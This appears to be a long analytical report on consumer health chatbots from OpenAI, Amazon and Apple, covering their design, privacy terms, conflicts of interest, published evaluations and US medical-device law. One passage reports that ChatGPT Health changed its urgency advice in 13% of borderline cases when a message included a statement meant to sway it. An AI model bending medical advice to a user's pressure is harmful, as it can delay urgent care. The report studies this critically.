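The gap between the models and the physicians is impressive, especially since OpenAI picked cases that its own models found hard. But OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes. The test also scores a single written reply, which favours thoroughness. A doctor who replied to the heart-rate user with one good question might score badly, although asking it could be the quickest way to find the cause.

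Users also can't tell from these scores exactly how good their own version of ChatGPT is. Free and paying users had different models in July, and on 7 October OpenAI began moving both groups to new ones, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. The published scores can change too, as they did on 22 September, when OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

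The most relevant test of ChatGPT Health would use connected data, because a model that writes excellent replies can still overlook a prescription or misread a month of readings. OpenAI says physicians tested the feature extensively with such data before the July release, but it gave no results in its announcement.

### What OpenAI says it is not for

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company tells users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. It intends users to connect only their own data, so a parent who wants help with a child's test results should use a separate account or project.

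ChatGPT Health isn't suitable for work use by hospitals or insurers, because OpenAI doesn't offer the contract that HIPAA would require. OpenAI directs them to its products for healthcare organisations and clinicians instead. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't describe the consumer version as HIPAA compliant.

Information and diagnosis are hard to tell apart when someone asks why their heart is beating faster. ChatGPT can say that an overactive thyroid is one possible cause, explain an old thyroid result and suggest asking the doctor for a new test, but it shouldn't tell the user that they have the disease. Many users will care less about this distinction than about which cause ChatGPT lists first.

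OpenAI tells users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help. During a conversation, the model has to recognise the emergency, and OpenAI says it trains its models to do this and to ask for missing details.

ChatGPT Health users have to arrange any care themselves. OpenAI doesn't describe any nurse or doctor who can take over the conversation, and the One Medical connection only imports records.

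## How Amazon Health AI works

Amazon owns a chain of clinics and an online pharmacy, so someone who asks Amazon Health AI a question can then see a clinician and order medicine from the same company. Amazon bought the pharmacy PillPack for $753 million in 2018 and the clinic chain One Medical for $3.49 billion in 2023, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). In Healthcare Brew's *How Amazon is approaching the healthcare AI race* (2026), One Medical's Andrew Diamond says no other company's assistant connects to a clinical network in the same app.

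### Two tests and two releases

Amazon tested two health chatbots in 2025, one for selected One Medical members and one for shoppers on its website and app. NBC Miami reported that the shopping chatbot answered general questions and directed people to Amazon's pharmacy and One Medical. Some of its answers had a "clinically verified" badge, meaning US-licensed clinicians had reviewed the information. EMARKETER's *Amazon readies Health AI chatbot for consumers* adds that the chatbot suggested both over-the-counter and prescription drugs and linked to products for sale.

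Amazon developed the current assistant from the One Medical test. It released the assistant to all One Medical members on 21 January 2026 and began opening it to other customers on 10 March. Digital Commerce 360 still described the shoppers' chatbot as a separate tool in January, and Amazon's March announcement doesn't mention that chatbot.

In September, the booking company Zocdoc began letting Health AI users book doctors in its network, according to Pennic (2026) in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*. Before that, Amazon had described bookings only with One Medical.

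### Asking about the heart rate

Suppose the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 has an Amazon account but isn't a One Medical member. They set up a personal health profile with two-step authentication and type their question on Amazon's website or in its app. Without access to their medical records, Health AI can explain the normal range and common causes of an increase, much as any chatbot would.

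For a more personal answer, the user can let One Medical fetch their records through health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share patients' files. These records can include diagnoses, medicines, lab results and clinical notes. The user doesn't have to find each clinic and sign in to its portal, as ChatGPT Health users do.

Amazon says Health AI can also use relevant health purchases from its store, such as vitamins or blood pressure monitors. This could help it account for over-the-counter medicines, such as decongestants, which often don't appear in medical records. But the user may have bought the medicine for someone else.

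Amazon doesn't mention data from phones or watches in its January or March announcement. The user would probably have to type in the readings, and might leave out that the rise began on day 13. If they remember the date, Health AI could compare it with the prescription in their record, which started on day 12. It also asks follow-up questions. In Amazon's example, a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season, and Health AI's questions help distinguish a routine illness from something more serious.

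Health AI can also act for the user by booking an appointment or requesting a prescription renewal. If a user's heart rate rose because their beta-blocker ran out three weeks ago, Health AI could send a renewal request to a One Medical clinician. The clinician decides whether to approve it, and the user chooses Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy. Based on their makers' descriptions, neither the Apple study's app nor ChatGPT Health can book appointments or request renewals.

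Fierce Healthcare quotes an example from Prakash Bulusu, the chief technology officer of Amazon Health Services. He had forgotten to have the blood tests that followed his annual check-up. Health AI flagged this in his first session, and he booked the appointment. Bulusu is describing his own product, but his example shows why access to records and the ability to book appointments work well together.

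### Several agents instead of one

Health AI combines several agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions, such as searching a calendar. The agents run on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for building software on a range of AI models. Amazon says it can use different models for different tasks, but doesn't name them.

A core agent talks with the user. Sub-agents handle specific tasks, which probably include booking and renewals. Auditor agents review conversations in real time, and sentinel agents monitor the whole system.

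A separate auditor can catch mistakes that the core agent makes while focusing on the user's latest message. An auditor that reads the whole conversation might connect signs of a blood clot that a user mentions in separate messages. But if the auditor runs on a model similar to the core agent's, it may miss the same problems.

Fixed rules can cover some of these gaps because software can apply them regardless of what the model outputs. Naji Shafi, who directs healthcare AI at Amazon's cloud business, said his team learned from Health AI's development to use such rules where a human must step in (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). For instance, a rule could always produce an emergency warning when a user reports fainting with chest pain.

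Amazon hasn't explained whether an auditor can stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it. Diamond told Healthcare Brew that a language model evaluates answers and passes the ones it flags to people. If those people review an answer after the user has read it, they can help Amazon improve the system, but the user may already have been falsely reassured.

### When a clinician takes over

Health AI refers users to a clinician if it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation, or if their symptoms or history call for human judgement. For example, recurring urinary tract infections are a reason to recommend an in-person visit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*. Users can also ask for a clinician. Fox News reports that Health AI may advise calling 911 if the symptoms suggest an emergency.

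The uncertainty rule wouldn't trigger a referral when the model is confidently wrong.

A One Medical doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant answers by message or video, or sees the patient in person. Users can choose whether to send the clinician a summary of the chat. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that this choice matters because some people tell an AI things they wouldn't tell their own doctor. But users who withhold the summary will have to repeat the relevant facts, and may leave out the one that explains their symptoms.

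The cost depends on the kind of visit. The prices below come from Amazon One Medical's *24/7 on-demand care with Prime*, except for the free offer, which Amazon announced in March.

| Type of care | Price |
|---|---|
| One-off consultation by message | From $29 |
| One-off consultation by video | From $49 |
| Message consultations under the Prime offer | Up to five free |
| One Medical membership, including on-demand virtual care | $99 a year with Prime, $199 without |
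| Scheduled visit, in person or remote | Billed to the patient or their insurer |

One-off consultations are for people aged 18 to 64 and cover more than 30 common conditions, such as colds, acne, pink eye and hair loss. Amazon's examples don't include an unexplained rise in heart rate, so the user with that symptom may need a membership or a scheduled visit, even if they have five free consultations available. They would probably also need a blood test to check their thyroid.

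Amazon's *Health AI Introductory Offer* excludes people in ten states and anyone covered by a government health plan such as Medicare or Medicaid, public programmes mainly for older people and people on low incomes. The five free consultations are per Prime account, not per family member, and customers can use them only in 2026.

People on low incomes may have the most trouble seeing a clinician after using the chatbot. Outside Washington, DC, One Medical can't treat patients whose only coverage is Medicaid. These patients can ask Health AI about their heart rate for free, but if it recommends a visit, they will have to look for a clinician elsewhere, perhaps through Zocdoc.

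### Health data and shopping data

One Medical is a healthcare provider, so it has to follow HIPAA. Amazon says that all conversations with Health AI take place in a HIPAA-compliant environment. Amazon encrypts the conversations and restricts who can see them. It also says that it doesn't sell customers' personal data.

Amazon promises not to use protected health information from One Medical or Amazon Pharmacy for Amazon Ads or to market "general merchandise" in its store. Health AI can look at a user's health purchases, but a heart problem mentioned in their medical record shouldn't lead the store to show them running shoes.

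The phrase "general merchandise" leaves some uncertainty about health products. Amazon says Health AI recommends them when users ask for them, while PPC Land says it recommends them when they suit the context. If PPC Land is right, someone who asks only whether to worry about their pulse could be shown a heart-rate monitor for sale.

Amazon can also use health information to promote its own medical services. Amazon's (2025) privacy notice for patients, last updated in October, treats One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy as a single organisation under HIPAA. It says the two will use patients' information to tell patients about their "programs and services", and will ask permission before any marketing for which HIPAA requires it.

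Conversations don't automatically become part of the user's medical record. Patients can ask Amazon to delete their health data, but Amazon says the law requires it to keep some records, such as prescriptions and visit notes. Relatives who share Prime benefits may see how many free consultations remain, which could reveal that someone in the household has used one, but they can't see other health information.

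Amazon uses conversations to improve its models. It says it trains them on "abstracted patterns" that contain no directly identifying information. For example, if many patients ask whether two medicines are safe together, Amazon may use that pattern to improve later answers. Apple says it won't use study data to train AI models, and OpenAI lets users turn training off. Amazon's announcement doesn't mention a setting to turn training off.

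### Testing without published results

Before release, Amazon's clinical team tested Health AI on many invented conversations about clinical safety, emergencies and compliance. Amazon requires it to do at least as well as clinicians on safety-critical decisions.

Simulated conversations let a company test how its AI handles rare emergencies thousands of times without endangering anyone. But they may be easier for the AI than real ones if the simulated patient describes every symptom clearly. A real user might write "heart going a bit quick, prob nothing" and mention fainting only if asked.

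Amazon gives no results from these tests in its announcements and appears not to have published any elsewhere. It also hasn't said how it measured the clinicians' performance. OpenAI's HealthBench has limitations, but other researchers can study its questions and scoring. For Health AI, outsiders have only Amazon's description of the tests and its executives' assessments of the results.

Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that the system's performance is "really extraordinary" after "many hundreds of thousands" of interactions, which include both members' conversations and simulated ones. A small share goes to human clinicians, which could mean that Health AI makes few mistakes or that the automated checks miss many of them. To find out, clinicians would need to review a random sample of the answers that passed the checks.

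In November, Will Kimbrough, chief clinical AI officer at Amazon Health Services, again described testing, AI monitoring and ongoing human review, according to Kayser. The report gives no error rates for Health AI.

### How Amazon makes money from the answers

Health AI is free to use, but its answers can lead users to pay Amazon for a consultation or a One Medical membership, and then for the medicine that the clinician prescribes. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that Amazon wanted a larger audience for Health AI, "especially if it helps people discover" One Medical's care.

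Patients can use Health AI, One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy together for weight-loss treatment. A user who asks Health AI about losing weight could go on to a One Medical consultation about GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite. The consultation costs $39 by message or $59 by video, according to Pennic's *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States* (2026). If the clinician prescribes a drug, the patient pays for it separately and can buy it from Amazon Pharmacy. Amazon says the pharmacy offers same-day delivery of these drugs in nearly 3,100 cities.

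This creates a conflict of interest, because a company that sells care and medicines has a financial reason to recommend them. A worried user can't easily tell whether they need what it recommends. The heart-rate user might pay for a visit and a home monitor when the sensible advice was to sleep more and check again in two weeks.

Amazon doesn't address this objection directly in its announcements, but it says users can take prescriptions to any pharmacy. In its terms for one-off visits, Amazon (2024) says that the company running the service doesn't influence clinicians' professional judgement. Diamond also told Healthcare Brew that "a very significant percentage" of users in the One Medical app got what they needed without a clinician, which would be unlikely if Health AI sent everyone to a paid visit.

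The promise about clinicians' judgement doesn't cover Health AI, which helps users decide whether to contact a clinician. Diamond's evidence also comes from One Medical members, who pay a yearly fee that includes on-demand virtual care. An extra virtual visit by a member uses a clinician's time but brings in no extra fee, so Amazon saves money when Health AI answers the question instead. The financial risk is that Health AI will recommend too few visits to members and too many to customers who pay for each consultation. Amazon could check for both problems by comparing how often Health AI refers each group for the same symptoms.

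## What is known about whether health chatbots help people

HealthBench and Amazon's simulated conversations test a chatbot's responses, but they can't measure what people do after reading them. Several research teams have studied how people use these systems or tested the advice under conditions closer to real use, with mixed results.

### The Oxford study

In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home and decide what to do. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

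Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. They had to agree unanimously on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. For the headache, these included meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

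The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also tested the models without participants by giving them the full scenarios.

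| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Better than people using the models |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as people using the models |

People did worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than without one. The control group named one in a little under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbots made no clear difference to whether people chose the right course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

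ABC News cited the 95% and 35% figures in its report on Apple's study but did not mention the control group. Without that comparison, the 35% could simply mean the scenarios were hard.

### Where the right answers got lost

When the models worked alone, they had the whole scenario, but when a participant used them, they had only what that person typed. In those conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants included one in their final answer less than 35% of the time. This drop between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer was larger than the drop between the models' results alone and their replies in conversation.

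This is partly because the chatbots gave people several possibilities to choose from. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and seven of those users added symptoms later. In the wider set, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

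Command R+ could search the internet before answering, but the people who used it did no better than the others. This suggests that the cited sources Apple is relying on to improve answers may not help people, although a library of medical journals should provide better material than the open web.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than real ones, choosing the best course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. Amazon may use more realistic simulations in its own testing, but it would need to check them against real customers to know whether they are more realistic.

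### Newer models, same people

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. OpenAI's later models score much higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench.

A current chatbot would probably do better in the same experiment. When the old models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition almost every time but were much weaker at judging urgency, so newer models have more room to improve on urgency. OpenAI says it now trains its models to ask for missing details, which should help with incomplete first messages. It is harder to predict whether people would make better use of the replies. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound and say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users.

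The participants also weren't ill. A real patient who is asked "does it hurt to bend your neck?" can try it, while someone playing a role can only reread the description. But a frightened patient may write a worse message than a calm volunteer.

### Testing ChatGPT Health on emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of one of the three products. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran the test from 9 to 11 January, just after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. They entered written cases instead of recruiting patients.

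The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood pressure and lab results. They entered each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a statement meant to sway the chatbot's judgement. This gave 960 responses, half of them to cases with a single correct level of urgency.

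| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The result in the last row led to headlines such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. That figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses about only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health's advice wasn't urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. In those responses, it suggested seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

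Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. It told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these cases, it missed 17% of emergencies instead of 52%. The share it would miss among real users depends on how often each illness comes up, so neither percentage is an estimate of that share.

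Extra data improved some responses and worsened others. When the correct advice was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave it in 66% of responses with measurements and 5% without them. But all five errors on ketoacidosis occurred in the version with lab results, and ChatGPT Health called stable readings "reassuring" in several of the explanations. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT showed a crisis notice in all 16 responses without lab results and in none of the 16 with them. OpenAI, Amazon and Apple all invite users to share health data, so the effect of that data is worth testing in each of their systems.

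The advice changed in 13% of borderline cases with the swaying statement and in 3% without it. Race and gender had no statistically clear effect, but there were so few errors that the test could have missed a modest effect.

### How the format changes the result

The researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters and not ask questions. People don't usually talk to a chatbot this way.

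Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, which used an asthma case they wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer by choosing a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

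In their second experiment, which used the original cases, six models given the original prompt gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same 60 cases. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models with that prompt recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely.

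All of those free-text errors were recommendations to get medical help the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if they had certain warning signs. In a real conversation the patient could check for the signs and reply, but the test ended after one message.

The 52% figure is therefore uncertain, but the replication gives no strong reason to be less concerned. Someone with a serious asthma attack who reads "get seen today" may wait until after work. Doctors also disagree about how urgently patients need care. A physician reviewed 15 of the most disputed answers and chose an urgency level within the original study's accepted range for only six.

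ChatGPT Health has changed since January. According to the study log, the model was a small version of GPT-5. OpenAI has since moved its users to newer models, which the company says handle emergencies better.

### Trials with people who had appointments

Two studies in 2026 give better news about chatbots, and both involved people preparing to see a real doctor.

Google ran the first of these studies in its Google Health app, with US adults who used Android phones. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that helped people prepare for a doctor's visit with a control chatbot that had only minimal instructions. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preparation chatbot asked about the visit and the person's symptoms, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

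| | Preparation chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Were satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinicians rated every preparation step as comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

The results show that a chatbot's written instructions can make a considerable difference even when the model stays the same. They don't show that either chatbot worked better than pen and paper, because every participant had a chatbot. The researchers excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy.

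The clinicians' ratings and the participants' ratings weren't significantly correlated, so a person who felt well prepared hadn't necessarily had a conversation that a clinician would rate highly. This is particularly relevant to Apple, which plans to rely heavily on participants' ratings and surveys.

The other study, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits in a month at a large public hospital in China. The researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, then used hospital records to see what the doctors did.

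Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change. Patients with access were also 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was marginally significant, and those who didn't return might have sought care elsewhere.

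Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If it affected only those who used it, its effect on them would be about six times the average effect across all patients with access. Chen and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot cut the chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16 percentage points.

This may be because, in the conversations, the chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers link this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could bring a lawsuit but an unnecessary test usually won't.

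Fewer prescriptions are probably a benefit where doctors overprescribe antibiotics. The researchers found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes, but they couldn't rule out that some patients missed medicine they needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctors' advice, although doctors found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. These results are strong evidence that a chatbot can change medical care as well as how people feel about it.

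### What Apple could add with 200,000 people

If Apple enrolls all 200,000 participants, it could measure comprehension much more precisely than any of these teams. Suppose participants read an answer, then pick the symptom that calls for an ambulance, and 60% get it right. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with 600 people and about 0.2 points with 200,000. Apple could also study small groups. If 1% of participants were over 75, that would be 2,000 people, enough to estimate their result to within about 2 points.

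Apple can also study how people use a health chatbot over a year to ask about their real concerns. It could see whether people return after a poor answer, whether they open the citations when the topic is serious, and how their trust changes with experience. The Oxford study couldn't address any of this because its participants used a chatbot for one or two invented illnesses.

Apple could test whether the chatbot improves decisions by adapting Oxford's design. It could show participants a written case with a known best course of action, then randomly assign half of them to use the app and the others to use whatever they like. This would take perhaps ten minutes and wouldn't put anyone at risk.

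Better health is harder to demonstrate because many problems go away without treatment. A participant whose pulse fell from 70 in December to 60 in February may credit the chatbot for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Apple would need a similar group without the chatbot, for example volunteers who answer the same surveys while waiting six months for access. It would also need to know how both groups' health changed, preferably from medical records. Chen and colleagues used random assignment and hospital records. Apple mentions neither random assignment nor following participants' medical outcomes in its announcement.

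Harvard professor John Brownstein told ABC News that researchers need to know whether people "ultimately make better health decisions". As described so far, Apple's study can collect participants' opinions on this and their accounts of what they did.

### A harm to one user in 10,000

If the chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000 over the year, perhaps by persuading them to delay urgent treatment, that would be 20 people on average among 200,000 participants, though chance alone could easily make it 12 or 29. If only 20,000 people joined, the average would be two.

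Apple might not hear about most of the 20. If 40% of participants were still answering surveys, about eight of the 20 could report what happened. The number would probably be lower, because people in hospital are less likely to fill in a survey and people who have died can't.

Even if Apple counted every harmful delay, it couldn't tell from the total how many the chatbot had caused. Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 has the same kind of delay each year without using any chatbot. Apple would then expect 200 cases among its participants, and the 20 caused by the chatbot would raise the total to 220.

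Even with a comparison group, 200,000 people would be too few to detect the extra harm reliably. If Apple gave the chatbot to a random half of them, it would expect about 110 cases in that half and 100 in the other. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten with numbers this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra harm, the usual statistical standard, Apple would need about 1.6 million people in each group.

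A harm caused by the chatbot is easier to detect if it hardly ever happens otherwise. If the chatbot told people to take a poisonous dose of a common medicine, ten poisonings in one group and none in the other would be convincing, and a doctor who read the ten conversations might spot the cause after the first two. For rare harms, investigating individual cases may be more useful than comparing totals. Apple would have to ask participants about emergency visits and keep the conversations long enough to check them. OpenEvidence reportedly deletes its copies within 24 hours, so this would depend on what Apple keeps.

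Apple's study could still rule out some larger dangers. If it followed 200,000 people to the end and found no cases of a particular harm, the true rate would very probably be below about 1 in 67,000. But the follow-up has to be good, because harm to people who stop answering could go unrecorded.

### Who joins and who keeps answering

A larger study reduces random error, but not the bias from an unrepresentative sample. Apple's participants need a recent iPhone and enough interest in health or technology to volunteer. Bean and colleagues recruited far fewer people but chose them to resemble the UK population, so their results may apply better to an average adult.

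Apple asks participants for details such as age and education, so it can correct for some differences between them and the population. Suppose 80% of graduates and 60% of other participants understand an answer, and graduates make up 70% of the study but 40% of the population. The study's overall result would be 74%, but Apple could reweight the groups to get a more realistic 68%. It can't do this for traits it doesn't measure, such as a tendency to trust Apple.

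Many participants also drop out. In Google's study, 5,960 people joined and were randomly assigned, but only 1,656 started using the chatbot. After the researchers removed empty, unrelated and ineligible conversations, 866 remained, with survey responses for 460 of them and two-week follow-ups for 95. At the same rate, Apple would get about 3,200 follow-ups from 200,000 participants. Apple may well do better because its participants download an app made for the study, but it is asking for a much longer commitment.

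Dropout can make a chatbot seem to be improving. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 800 are satisfied after the first month. By the second month, a tenth of the satisfied people and half of the dissatisfied ones have left. Of the 820 who remain, 720 are satisfied, so the satisfaction rate has risen from 80% to 88% even though neither the chatbot nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Apple could detect this by comparing the early answers of people who stayed with those of people who left.

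### What OpenAI and Amazon could learn from their users

OpenAI has far more users than Apple's study will have participants. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A problem that harmed 1 in 10,000 of them would harm 23,000 people. OpenAI could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its health instructions and compare what happened to each group afterward. Each group could include 1.6 million people or more if necessary.

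OpenAI could also learn about some medical outcomes. ChatGPT receives updates to the records that users connect, so a new diagnosis of an overactive thyroid could appear two months after a conversation about a faster pulse. People who connect their records aren't typical patients, and OpenAI would need to keep its promises about how it uses that data, but the information would be much better than a satisfaction rating.

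Amazon may be in an even better position to study missed illness. If Health AI told 5,000 One Medical members that their cough didn't need a visit, Amazon could count how many were diagnosed with pneumonia within two weeks, then compare that rate with the rate among similar members who got the same advice from a nurse. One Medical's notes would show some cases, and records from outside hospitals could show more.

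Both companies released their assistants in stages. If they had admitted people from the waiting list at random, they could have made a fair comparison between those who got access early and those still waiting. Neither company has said that it did this.

OpenAI has published its HealthBench scores, but neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have published a study of what happened to users' health after they followed its chatbot's advice.

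Usage data also doesn't show whether people understood an answer, which Apple could ask about in its surveys. When someone opens an answer about their heart rate and then closes the app, the company's logs look the same whether they understood it, misunderstood it or gave up halfway through.

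## When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

US law generally treats software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. A company may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing such software. Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act.

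The FDA assesses each of a chatbot's functions separately. A function is a medical device if the company intends it for a medical purpose and none of Congress's exclusions applies. Even then, the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules.

### What the company intends

The FDA infers a company's intentions from its labels, advertising and other statements, and from how it distributes the product. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that turns on a light. The app isn't a device if the company offers it as an ordinary torch, but the same app is a device if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

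The FDA judges each function separately, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions. Separating these functions is harder with a chatbot, because a user can ask for a running plan and then for a diagnosis in the same text box. The FDA lists unclear boundaries on intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

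Apple, OpenAI and Amazon all say that their assistants aren't meant to diagnose or treat. These disclaimers are evidence of intent, but so are the companies' other statements. OpenAI's January announcement lists explaining lab results and interpreting wearable data among the tasks people need help with. Amazon offers guidance on "symptoms, conditions, potential treatments" and helps users choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care. Apple is more restrained, and refers to "everyday health questions" and approachably worded medical information.

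The companies can argue that their chatbots provide general patient education, which the FDA doesn't treat as a device function. The FDA's examples of such education include helping patients work out what to ask their doctor, and Apple's work on preparing for appointments fits this well. The argument is weaker when a chatbot uses someone's own readings to tell them whether they need to see a doctor.

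### The exclusion for healthy living

Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA also has a broader policy of not enforcing device requirements for low-risk general wellness products. It revised this policy on 6 January in *General Wellness* (2026).

The policy covers claims about topics such as sleep, fitness, weight and stress. A company may mention a chronic disease if it claims only that healthy habits may help reduce the risk of the disease or help people live well with it. Wearables may show trends and baselines and relate them to sleep or activity. A product may also suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

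A chatbot could tell the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70, "Your heart rate has gone up this month, and you've slept and exercised less. You may want to talk to a doctor." This would probably qualify as general wellness. A more useful reply would be "This could be an overactive thyroid, so ask for a blood test," but that probably wouldn't qualify, because it names a disease and recommends a specific clinical step.

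The difference matters more in an emergency. Someone who is breathless after a long flight needs to know that they may have a blood clot and should go to hospital now. A chatbot whose warnings were worded to stay within the wellness policy could tell them only that an evaluation may be helpful.

Health assistants name diseases all the time, so the wellness policy can cover only part of what they do.

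### The exclusion for doctors' software

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them. The table shows how these criteria would probably apply to OpenEvidence when a doctor uses it and to the same engine in Apple's app.

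| Criterion | A doctor uses OpenEvidence | A participant uses Apple's app |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Met for ordinary written questions | Depends on the data shared |
| Works from medical information, such as records or published studies | Met | Probably met |
| Supports a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement | Probably met | Not met |
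| Lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation | Probably met, except in urgent cases | Not met |

Software that may be exempt when clinicians use it therefore isn't exempt when consumers do. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Congress limited the exemption to professionals in the law itself, so the FDA can't remove that limit by revising its guidance.

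The restriction makes some sense, because a doctor is trained to notice when a linked article covers only, for example, heart patients in their seventies. Apple's plain-language answers may help participants understand the same evidence, but they don't meet the criterion, which requires the software to be for professionals. The law allows patients and doctors to use versions of the same tools, as Robert Wachter hopes they will, but the exemption for the doctors' version can't cover the patients' version.

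Sharing HealthKit data may create another problem. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns fails the first criterion. Software that analyses hourly heart rates to detect a patient's deterioration also fails it. Software that uses daily heart rates from a wearable to predict hospital stays for heart failure is a device for other reasons, but the FDA doesn't say that it fails the first criterion.

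So one resting heart rate per day might be acceptable, while readings every few minutes probably wouldn't be. If the app analysed the frequent readings for a medical purpose, it could fail the first criterion even if the user was a doctor.

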